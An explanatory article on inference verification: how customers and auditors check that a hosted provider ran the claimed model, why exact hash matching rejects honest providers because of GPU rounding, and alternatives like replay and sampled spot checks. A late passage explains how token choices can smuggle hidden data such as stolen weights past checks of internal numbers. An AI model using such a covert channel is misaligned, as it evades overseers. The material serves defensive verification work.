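# Verifying that a remote party ran a claimed model: why comparing output hashes rejects honest providers, and what can replace it

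## What must be checked when someone else runs the model?

Inference verification means establishing which AI model a remote computer ran, and with what settings, when the person asking sees only the output. (Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.) Verification is needed because most people who use large models don't run them themselves. They send text to a company's servers through an API, a programming interface that takes a request and returns an answer, and they get back text with a model name supplied by the company. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, describes such names as claims, not as proof of what ran. It also notes that few customers avoid the problem by running the model themselves, because of the hardware required. The smallest recommended installation of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese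 company Moonshot AI, takes 16 high-end chips.

The obvious check is to rerun the model on a trusted machine and compare the two outputs, or their hashes (short digests). Honest providers often fail this check because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently. Customers and auditors both face this problem, as would inspectors enforcing an AI treaty.

### From weights to text

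A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay put. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion of them and uses about 13 billion at each step, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page. (OpenRouter is a marketplace that forwards requests to competing hosts.)

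The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, one run through the weights, called a forward pass, yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. A second and much cheaper procedure, sampling, then picks one token. Most serving software does this by the Gumbel-Max method, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, set out in the course of designing a verification scheme. The software draws a random number *g* for each token *i* and picks the token with the highest total:

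t = argmax over i of (ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. At T = 0 the random term vanishes and the token with the highest logit is always chosen (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures, unlikely tokens are chosen more often. Providers usually discard the least likely tokens beforehand, keeping only the *k* most likely ones (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p* (top-p).

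The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so anyone with the same seed gets the same numbers. Two machines with identical logits, settings and seed therefore pick the same token. Randomness doesn't prevent a verifier who knows the seed from checking the output.

The software then adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the procedure for the next one. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single different choice near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

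Nearly all of a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and providers run it on GPUs, chips that do thousands of small calculations at once. A small program called a kernel performs each operation, and the same multiplication may have several kernels, each tuned to a certain chip or matrix size. Providers also process many customers' requests together in a batch, because fetching the weights from memory takes about as long for several requests as for one. The customer doesn't see the kernels or the other requests in the batch, and the batch can change from moment to moment.

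The last thing to check is the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, enough for between two and three significant decimal digits. FP8 uses 8 bits. INT4 uses 4, which allows only sixteen values, and each group of weights shares a scale factor. A model with 284 billion weights takes up roughly 568 gigabytes in BF16, 284 in FP8 and 142 in INT4. Moving to fewer bits is called quantization, and it saves memory and time but loses some accuracy. Quantization is not a fault in itself. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page describes that model as INT4 from the start, so a host that runs it in INT4 is running it correctly.

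### The specification and the two errors

Whether a host is doing what it should depends on what it promised. Call the party that runs the model the provider, and the party that checks it the verifier. The specification is everything the provider promised to run: the weights, the number format, the prompt template (the fixed text and markers that the software wraps around a user's message), the sampling settings and the seed. Karvonen and colleagues state the verifier's problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

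- H₀: the provider followed the specification, and any difference between its output and the verifier's own calculation is harmless numerical noise.
- H₁: the provider departed from the specification in some way.

In this scheme, the verifier reduces the differences to a single number, S, and rejects the provider's work when S exceeds a threshold based on measurements of honest runs on trusted machines.

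A check can falsely reject an honest provider or falsely accept one that departed from the specification. With S fixed, lowering the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Karvonen and colleagues judge their detectors at a false rejection rate of 1 per cent, at which an honest provider would still fail about ten of every thousand checks.

The word "harmless" in H₀ is difficult to apply. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on two common serving programs with the same weights and settings. One program's results differed from the reference about as much as results produced with an FP8 KV cache. They count an FP8 cache as a misconfiguration, so they left that program out of their main honest sample, and they say that the user has to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. No measurement can make that decision, and a specification that names a model but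 not the serving software leaves it open.

### Ways to depart from the specification

A provider has plenty of ways to spend less than it charges for. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for cryptographic proofs of inference, gives a catalogue, and most of the following comes from it:

- Running a different model: a smaller, older or distilled one (a small model that learned to imitate a large one), perhaps only when the servers are busy.
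- Undisclosed quantization of the weights or the KV cache. *IRIS*, a method for auditing model gateways, appears in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which calls 4-bit service in place of 16-bit the "cost-relevant same-weights cheat".
- Using the right weights but skipping some of the work, by leaving out layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, accepting a small model's draft without checking it, or returning a stored answer to a similar request.
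- Changing the prompt: a cheaper hidden system prompt, another template, or a lower limit on how long the model reasons.
- Altering the sampling settings or the seed.

Bugs can cause several of the same effects even when the provider is honest and saves nothing. The verifier should still check for them, because the customer gets the wrong computation either way.

A provider competing with many others to sell the same model may be tempted to run something cheaper instead. OpenRouter's standard prices for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, for example, range from $0.14 to $1.32 per million output tokens.

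A provider can also run the claimed model for only some requests. Wu and colleagues describe a host that inspects each request, sends suspected tests to the genuine model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. If the test questions are public, the host can identify them with a lookup table. Keeping them secret only delays the problem, since the host sees every question on arrival and can learn to recognize the type.

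### Evidence that hosts of one model differ

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K2, so any company can host it. In 2025, Moonshot began comparing the tool calls produced by those hosts with those from its own service. Tool calls are structured commands that a model uses to make other software do something, such as run a search. Karvonen and colleagues cite results in which some hosts reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to Moonshot's service.

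That is less damning than it sounds, because Moonshot AI's official service, the reference, does not fully match itself either. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* computes an F1 score over 4,000 requests, combining the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. In the round of 15 November 2025, Moonshot ran its official service repeatedly and found an average score of only 76 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking and 84 per cent for the earlier K2 0905, which it attributed to the model's inherent randomness. It set the pass marks at 73 and 80. A score around 70 is therefore a real shortfall, but relative to 76 or 84 rather than 100. On K2 Thinking, NovitaAI missed the pass mark by less than a point, with 72.22, while Chutes scored 68.10 and made 3,657 tool calls where the official service made 1,958. On the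 older model, Nebius scored 50.60.

An honest provider can fall far short of the official service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of the genuine K2 0905 weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. This installation made 218 valid tool calls, while the official service made more than 1,200. The main cause was that vLLM silently dropped a setting that adds a marker at the end of the prompt to open the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. A second fault turned empty messages into a small data structure and pasted its printed form into the prompt, and a third discarded good tool calls because their labels were in a slightly different format. After repairs, the count rose to 1,007 and the similarity score to 83.57 per cent, almost exactly the score the official service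 gets when compared with itself.

By the definition above, the unrepaired installation had departed from the specification because it used the wrong prompt, so a good check ought to flag it even though nobody had cheated. Moonshot AI's later *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* similarly attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark results that users reported to wrong sampling settings, but the company also found that subtler differences between its own service and third-party hosts were widespread.

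A company can run its own model incorrectly. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the service behind its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers meant for longer inputs, and at the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, 2025). Another gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third was a sampling bug in which parts of the program used 16-bit numbers and parts used 32-bit, so they computed different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration. (Karvonen and colleagues count the stray characters and the dropped token as one bug; Anthropic counts them as two.) The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the company's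 own evaluations did not detect the problem that users were reporting. The postmortem is evidence of faulty inference at a leading laboratory, not of cheating, and it is Anthropic's own account, which its customers had no means of testing.

The widest spread between hosts comes from OpenRouter, which runs the same benchmarks against each host of a model. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, reproduced its scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 7 September 2026. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and τ²-Bench Airline has the model act as an airline's support agent and call the right tools. A selection:

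| Host | Declared format | GPQA Diamond | τ²-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | not declared | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| SiliconFlow | FP8 | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Reka AI | FP4 | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Morph | BF16 | 85.8% | 74.9% |
| Sail Research | FP4 | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | FP8 | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| DigitalOcean | not declared | 75.3% | 58.4% |

Most hosts score five to seven points below DeepSeek on the airline test. The standard deviation between runs in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* table is mostly between one and five points, so a gap of that size is hard to interpret for any single host. DigitalOcean's gap of 23 points is well outside that range. Moustafa says that every host serves exactly the same weights, but that is what the hosts advertise, and a benchmark score does not test it. The declared number format doesn't explain much either. The FP4 hosts mostly score in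 the same range as the FP8 hosts, and the only BF16 host scores lower on the science questions than a typical host in either group. Part of the spread may come from how hosts handle the reasoning-effort setting. Moustafa sent one prompt at three levels of effort and found that DigitalOcean was one of four hosts that did not seem to follow the setting. GMICloud was another of the four, but it still scored 89.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

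Wu and colleagues audited hosts of DeepSeek's model more directly in August 2026. They sent each host 600 one-token requests using 12 fixed prompts, then compared the frequency of each answer with the probability that DeepSeek's official endpoint gave it. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The official endpoint, tested against itself, scored −0.0007 (a correction for small samples can push the score slightly below zero). The six third-party hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and all six failed the test for equality, each with a corrected p-value of 0.00035.

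That is strong evidence that the outputs differ, but it isn't evidence of cheating, and Wu and colleagues do not present it as such. The test cannot distinguish a changed model from a changed number format or serving policy, and the first possible cause they list is an honest host that uses different software. A bigger divergence does not mean a worse service, either. DigitalOcean had the second-smallest average divergence of the six, and stood out only in a separate test of 20 long outputs, where it produced the most extreme single deviations. Yet its pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 82.6 per cent in the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model to 13.6 per cent in the quarter with the most. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional bad stretches do more damage the longer a task runs, but they call this exploratory, since timeouts and tool faults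 could produce the same pattern.

The nearest thing to evidence of cheating concerns resellers of closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls shadow APIs, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Poor scores alone could come from a bad connection or a bad prompt, so the researchers also sent 24 endpoints questions designed to identify the model behind each, and 11 endpoints failed this test.

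Zhang and colleagues claim substitution only when the answers match a specific other model, which is much stronger evidence than a difference alone. They hold that even a match supports this conclusion without proving it, and that it does not show what the operator intended. A reseller, for example, may not know which model its own supplier runs.

### Whether the verifier has the weights

Customers of the Kimi and DeepSeek hosts are far better placed to check their providers than Anthropic's customers are, because anyone can download the weights of the models those hosts serve. A verifier with the weights can use replay, which means feeding the prompt and the provider's finished output through the model in one pass and comparing the numbers at every position. The GPU can process the tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start, and Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput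 at three to five times that of generating the text. A customer who doesn't know the provider's seed can ask for temperature 0, which removes the sampling randomness. The verifier can also wait until the answers have arrived and then choose which ordinary traffic to check, which makes it much harder for a provider to behave well only when it suspects a test.

A customer of a closed model cannot use replay or related checks, which Song observes need the weights, the sampling seed and the full text that went into the model. The customer has neither the weights nor the seed, and cannot see the full text because it includes hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning. Other techniques need the model's internal activations or trusted instruments on the provider's machines, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that hosted services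 do not offer that access. A customer who buys through a reseller can at least compare its endpoint with the official one, as Zhang and colleagues did, but someone who buys directly from the maker has no second endpoint to compare. The remaining options are an auditor to whom the maker entrusts the weights, special hardware that attests to what it ran, or a proof of the kind Song proposes, which would let the customer check the computation while the weights stay secret.

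## How does a hash check work, and what does a match prove?

A verifier who has the weights and knows the seed can repeat the provider's computation. The strictest way to compare the two results is to hash both and accept only an exact match. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 always returns 256 bits.

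The check relies on two properties that NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its Secure Hash Standard. First, nobody can find two different files with the same hash using any realistic amount of computing. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. Second, changing even a single bit of a file almost certainly produces a hash that looks nothing like the old one. For example, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in the usual text encoding, and their SHA-256 hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

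For practical purposes, equal hashes mean the files are identical. When the hashes differ, the verifier can't tell where the files differ or by how much, so it can't distinguish a rounding difference in the last digit of one number from the use of a different model.

### Recompute and compare

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, set out a complete protocol of this kind for a commercial inference service. In outline:

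1. The customer signs a request that fixes everything that can affect the result: the model, the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the sampling settings, the seed and the prompt.
2. The provider runs the model and returns the output with a signed receipt, which contains a hash of the request and a hash of the output.
3. The provider publishes the request and output in encrypted form, so that a verifier can retrieve them later.
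4. For a fixed period, anyone may demand a rerun. The verifier then decrypts the record and runs the same request with the same software on the same type of GPU.
5. The verifier compares its own output with the provider's. If they differ, the provider loses money that it deposited in advance.

The receipt also prevents the provider from swapping the output afterwards, because a different output would not match the signed hash. A hash used this way is a commitment, which binds the provider to some data without revealing it. Commitments remain useful even when honest machines produce different numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes to confirm that stored data is what the provider originally recorded, but accepts small differences when recomputing the numbers.

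Alves and colleagues require an exact match, so they need machines that behave identically. In their tests, all 10,000 runs on two H100 machines gave matching hashes, but results from an H100 never matched those from an A100, the previous generation of the chip.

### Letting the majority decide

A customer with no trusted machine can send the same job to several providers and accept the answer that most of them return. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) proposes this for networks in which many independent computers serve the same model. However, every answer then costs several times as much.

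*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) reduces the computation needed by using a second server only occasionally. The customer gives both servers the same input and compares the hashes of their outputs. If the hashes differ, the whole network votes on who was at fault. A decision requires a two-thirds majority, and whoever is found at fault forfeits a deposit.

Voting fails if enough of the voters collude. If a fifth of the providers are working together, they will have a majority among three providers picked at random about 10 per cent of the time, and among seven about 3 per cent of the time. Zhang and Wang try to make collusion harder by picking the checkers at random after the first server has answered. They also hide all results until everyone has finished, so that a lazy checker can't copy someone else's.

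In EigenAI, a committee upholds a disputed result only if at least two thirds of its members reproduce it. Just over a third of the members can therefore get an honest provider punished, either by lying or by running the job on faulty equipment. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two thirds of the deposited money belongs to honest verifiers. If the share is exactly two thirds, a randomly drawn committee can easily have too few honest members to uphold an honest provider's result on their own.

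A majority also shows only that providers agree. If most providers run vLLM with the bug that dropped a marker from Kimi K2's prompts, they will outvote the one provider that has fixed it. Honest providers with different hardware may not form a majority, because each can return a different hash.

### What to hash

The simplest thing to hash is the output text. Two machines with slightly different logits usually still pick the same token, so most rounding differences don't change the hash. But when one flips a close choice, it changes everything that follows. A text hash also misses a good deal of cheating, because small changes to the model often leave the chosen token the same. Karvonen and colleagues often found that more than 95 per cent of tokens still matched the trusted configuration when the provider's setup was slightly wrong. If each token matched independently with probability 0.95,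 a ten-token answer would pass about 60 per cent of the time and a 200-token answer almost never. These figures are rough because real mismatches cluster where two tokens are nearly tied, but a text hash is clearly a weak test of short answers.

Hashing the logits is much stricter, because different weights or a different number format will change at least some of the scores even if the chosen tokens stay the same. Sending the hash instead of the logits also saves a lot of traffic. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so the logits for a 600-token answer take up about 180 megabytes at 16 bits each, while their hash takes up 32 bytes. Alves and colleagues hashed the prompt, the logits and the tokens together in their tests, which covers the sampling as well. However, the check fails if even one of the roughly 91 million logits changes in its last bit.

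Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, suggests hashing a single tensor (a block of numbers) from near the end of the computation, such as the model's internal state at the last layer for the last token, so the provider has very little to record. That state depends on results from all the earlier tokens and layers, so a change in any of them will normally alter it. But the check is just as sensitive to rounding, a mismatch doesn't show where the computations diverged, and the hash doesn't cover how the provider chose the tokens.

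A provider can use a tree of hashes to cover the intermediate steps. It hashes each piece of the computation, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, called the Merkle root. It publishes only the root. To reveal one piece later, it sends that piece and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, about 20 of them for a million pieces. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks it against the published one. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies such trees to the internal states that computers pass to each other when they share the work of running one model. The verifier can check one piece without the rest, and the parties to a dispute can search for the step where their results first differ. But rounding can make the hashes differ at any step.

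Jin and colleagues use a flatter arrangement. They split the model into groups of layers and hash its internal state at the boundaries. The untrusted provider makes these hashes, but each group's output is the next group's input, so the checks form a chain. The chain starts from the customer's input and a hash of the weights that the provider published before it knew the customer. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recording with one layer per group made inference 14 per cent slower and took up 3.75 megabytes per request. With four layers per group, the figures fell to 4 per cent and 0.84 megabytes.

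### Replay

A verifier can replay a finished answer in one pass through the model instead of regenerating it token by token. Each position depends only on the tokens before it, so the mathematical operations are the same as during generation. Generating a 600-token answer takes about 600 passes, and the GPU rereads the weights from memory in each one. Replay increases throughput only three to five times, rather than several hundred, largely because providers already use each read of the weights to serve many customers' requests.

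Replay also stops differences from spreading. When a verifier regenerates an answer, nearly everything after the first different token may count as a mismatch. In replay, the verifier continues from the provider's own text at each position, so it gets a separate comparison there. If it knows the seed, it can also work out which token the sampler should have picked. Fingerprints work similarly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the verifier runs the model on the provider's output and checks that the internal numbers match.

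Serving software may use different kernels for reading a long text and for writing one token at a time, which Cankaya lists among the causes of rounding differences. Since hashes match only when the logits are identical, a hash recorded during generation can fail against a replay on the same machine. *HadAgent* (2026), a design for a network of AI servers, has verifiers recompute deterministic tasks in one forward pass. Determinism alone does not guarantee a bit-for-bit match there, because reading and writing can each be repeatable and still give different results.

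### How many records to check

A verifier doesn't have to check everything. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the provider's records are false and that the verifier picks *k* records at random. Each pick lands on a true record with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If a small fraction *p* of records is false, roughly 3/*p* checks give the same chance. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of checks, so a big provider needs no more checks than a small one. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting false reporting of 0.1 per cent of records. For a model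 that uses 100 billion weights per token, these checks would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for OpenRouter's daily traffic.

The formula holds only for independent picks. Cankaya's 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64, but the calculation counts each sequence as a separate pick. A provider that falsified whole batches would be subject to only 50 independent picks, and the chance of detecting a 0.1 per cent rate would drop from 96 per cent to about 5 per cent. Spot checks are also poor at finding a rare but important lie. For example, 300 checks will find a single false record among a million only 0.03 per cent of the time.

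The calculation also assumes that false records always fail the check and true ones always pass. If rounding differences made 1 per cent of true records fail, 300 checks of an honest provider would have the same 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure.

How much checking is enough depends on the penalty as well. Zhang and Wang show that honesty is the most profitable strategy in their system if the probability *q* of checking a job satisfies:

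q > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

Here C is the cost of running the model, R is the payment, S is the deposit that a cheater loses, and r is the share of the network that the cheater controls. If the payment and deposit together total 100 times the running cost, and the cheater controls a tenth of the network, checking just over 1.1 per cent of jobs is enough. But this assumes that a server cheating alone can gain only the payment. Alves and colleagues, who want AI models to settle bets in prediction markets, allow for any gain G and require (1 − q)G < qS. If rigging one bet is worth as much as the deposit, the verifiers have to check more than half of the results.

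The provider must not know in advance which records the verifier will pick. The safest order is for the provider to commit to all its records before the verifier draws the sample, as in *VeriLLM*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same order for treaty inspections. Devices on a data centre's cables would hash all traffic in and out, and inspectors would later pick hashes and demand the data behind them. Jin and colleagues warn that a provider may learn the verifier's habits if checks begin during a long job, so they prefer to wait until the job has finished.

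The sample should also come from ordinary traffic. *HadAgent* instead draws its random re-checks from public benchmarks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in spot checks at temperature 0, since a provider could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

### What a match leaves open

A matching text hash shows that the provider returned the text that the specified model would have produced. The same text could also have come from another model or from a stored copy of an earlier answer. Zhang and Wang's proof assumes that two servers that aren't colluding will never match unless both are honest. That is unrealistic for a yes-or-no question, because a cheap model will often agree with an expensive one, and two servers that have independently switched to the same cheap model will agree nearly every time. A customer who only wanted that one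 answer loses nothing in these cases, but an auditor learns very little about which model ran.

Matching internal numbers are much harder to get from the wrong model, but they don't show that the right model wrote the text. A provider can take any text, run the specified model over it once, and record the numbers. Those numbers will fit the text even if the model would never have written it. In Karvonen and colleagues' terms, the match proves "reconstructability" but not "generation authenticity".

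A provider could write the answer with a small model, run the large one over it once to get the numbers, and still keep much of the saving. The paper's own figures suggest that one pass over a finished text is several times cheaper than generating it. The paper nevertheless argues that a provider has little to gain from this, because it must still pay to run the right model.

Besides saving money, another motive for cheating is to send hidden messages. Someone who controls the choice of tokens can use them to carry, for example, pieces of a stolen model's weights. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, according to Cankaya and colleagues. A check of internal numbers alone doesn't limit this, because it accepts any text.

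The verifier therefore also has to check the sampling, by comparing each token with the one that the seed and settings determine. The customer or the verifier should choose the seed, because a provider that chose its own could try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best, and any of those answers would pass.

Even when the text, logits and sampling all match, the verifier learns only that the provider followed the specification, which may itself contain a mistake such as the wrong prompt template. A match also doesn't reveal everything else the machine was doing. The number of requests in a batch can affect rounding, so an unreported extra request sometimes changes the hash. But Cankaya found that some batches of different sizes gave identical results, and that the content of the other requests never made any difference.

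## Why do honest machines produce different bits?

A computer rounds after almost every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which it adds the terms. That order varies with the chip, the software and the size of the batch, which is why an extra request in a batch can change another request's hash even though the two are mathematically independent. A machine that repeats the same work under the same conditions nearly always gets the same bits, so honest machines usually disagree because their conditions differ, and only rarely because something in them is random.

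### Rounding and order

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. BF16 has 8 significant bits, FP16 has 11, and FP32 has 24. BF16 has a longer exponent than FP16, so its largest value is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, like FP32's, while FP16's is 65,504.

With a fixed number of significant bits, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is zero, which is 256. The grouping of the additions therefore changes the answer:

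- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, a study of the arithmetic inside NVIDIA's GPUs, give an FP16 example in which the whole answer disappears. FP16 numbers just below 65,504 are 32 apart, so adding 1 to −65,504 leaves it unchanged:

- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how many different results can come from adding the same numbers in different orders. It adds four numbers and their negatives, which should sum to zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different values.

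Language models constantly add up long lists of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a dot product, which the GPU computes by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results, often thousands of them. Attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers, also involve long sums. Programmers call such a sum a reduction, and the order of its additions the reduction order.

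In practice, GPUs usually add in FP32 even when the inputs have 16 bits, and in FP32 the sum 256 + 1 + 1 from the BF16 example comes to 258 in any order. The GPU then rounds the total to 16 bits to store it, which hides most small differences but magnifies a few. If one order of addition gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, BF16 stores the first as 256 and the second as 258, so a difference of 0.00006 becomes 2. This rarely happens to any particular number, but a model calculates many millions of them for a long prompt, and each layer starts from the previous layer's results, so a difference in one layer can carry into later ones.

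### What the chip decides

Most of the arithmetic happens in tensor cores, circuits on NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply small blocks of two matrices in a single instruction. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's manual, in which the tensor cores' accumulation order and rounding are "unspecified". Researchers have therefore had to work out the rules by feeding the circuits carefully chosen numbers.

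Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, did this for eleven GPUs. They found that a tensor core adds a whole group of products to the running total at once. It lines them up with the largest one, cuts off any bits beyond a fixed width, adds up what remains, and cuts the result down to FP32. The order within a group doesn't matter, but the group size and the width depend on the generation of the chip. For 16-bit inputs and FP32 results, they are:

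| Chips | Products added at once | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

An A100 and an H100 get different results when adding one product equal to 1 and four products equal to 2⁻²⁵. The A100 keeps 24 binary places, so it cuts off the four small products and returns exactly 1. The H100 keeps 25, so it includes them and returns 1 + 2⁻²³, the next FP32 number above 1. Each chip gives the same result every time because the number of places it keeps is built into its circuit.

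The gap is wider in FP8, where the circuits of the L40S and the H100 keep only 13 binary places and those of the newer B200 keep 25. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), AMD's hardware evaluates dot products in a significantly different way from NVIDIA's. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude that a fixed order of additions isn't enough to get the same bits from both companies' chips, because the chips round intermediate results differently.

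Some differences come from functions that machines approximate, rather than from sums. Attention needs exponentials, and normalization needs square roots. IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic, prescribes the exact result of an addition or a multiplication but not of an exponential. NVIDIA's chips use built-in lookup tables to approximate exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots. Cankaya recorded the outputs of these circuits and found them repeatable, but up to two units in the last binary place away from the correctly rounded value. The tables vary between chip designs. Models also mark each token's position with sines and cosines, whose computed values depend on the mathematical library, so a GPU and a CPU may start from slightly different numbers.

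### How software divides up a sum

Tensor cores handle only small blocks, so software decides how to combine their results. The most powerful H100 has 132 processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and a kernel has to keep as many of them busy as possible. Usually, it cuts the output matrix into tiles and gives each processor a tile. The processor computes every sum in that tile from beginning to end.

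Assigning each output tile to one processor works poorly when there are few tiles. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output matrix cut into tiles of 128 by 128. This makes only 64 tiles, so more than half of the H100's processors would be idle. A split-K kernel uses more processors by dividing each sum among several of them. For instance, four processors might each add 1,024 terms of a 4,096-term sum, after which the kernel combines the four subtotals. The result is mathematically the same, but the rounding is different.

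Many other choices affect the order of addition. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces how a GPU adds up a list. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, groups of 32 threads combine their subtotals, and then the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads or the shape of the tiles can therefore change the bits, while changing how far ahead a kernel loads its data affects only the speed.

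Yang and colleagues also list a cause that doesn't involve a change in order. A kernel may multiply and add in two steps, rounding after each, or use a combined instruction built into NVIDIA GPUs that rounds only once. With three significant decimal digits, computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in two steps gives 0, because the product 1.0201 is rounded to 1.02 before the subtraction. The combined instruction gives 0.0001.

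Programmers rarely make these choices themselves. They call a library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, which picks a kernel using unpublished rules. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran cuBLAS in FP32 with identical inputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using seven combinations of matrix shape and weight format. Results from the A100 and the L40S differed on all seven, those from the A100 and the H100 on four, and those from the H100 and the L40S on five. In each of these cases 88 to 99 per cent of the numbers differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the scale of the output. Cooper and colleagues attribute the matching results to cuBLAS happening to pick the same kernel for both chips.

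Some software chooses a kernel with an autotuner, which times many versions on the machine it is running on and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three chips, and it picked the same version on each for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single chip, the choice changed for one shape in nine, because some versions were almost equally fast and small variations in timing decided between them. Two identical machines with identical software could therefore end up with different kernels if each tuned itself. Each machine would then reproduce its own outputs exactly, but the two machines' hashes might never match.

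**Batch size.** Libraries choose kernels by the shape of the matrices, which depends on the batch size. The matrix has one row for every prompt token in the batch while the model processes prompts, but only one row per request while it generates output. A kernel that suits 2,000 rows is often slow for one row, so the library switches to another. According to Thinking Machines, the fastest kernels at a batch size of 1 usually don't use tensor cores.

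Thinking Machines demonstrates the effect with a single matrix multiplication. It computes one row alone and then in a batch of 2,048, and the results differ by as much as 1,669.25. The inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, and each sum adds 4,096 products with an average size of about 500,000. The difference is therefore less than a millionth of the total size of those products, but it is still enough to change a hash.

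Attention is harder to keep constant because its sums run over all the earlier tokens. Kernels often split a long conversation into sections so that several processors can work on it, and the number of sections may depend on how many other requests are waiting. The grouping of the additions can also depend on how much of the text is already in the KV cache. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32 and handles stored tokens separately from new ones. With 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks plus two, but it needs only four if all 128 tokens are new.

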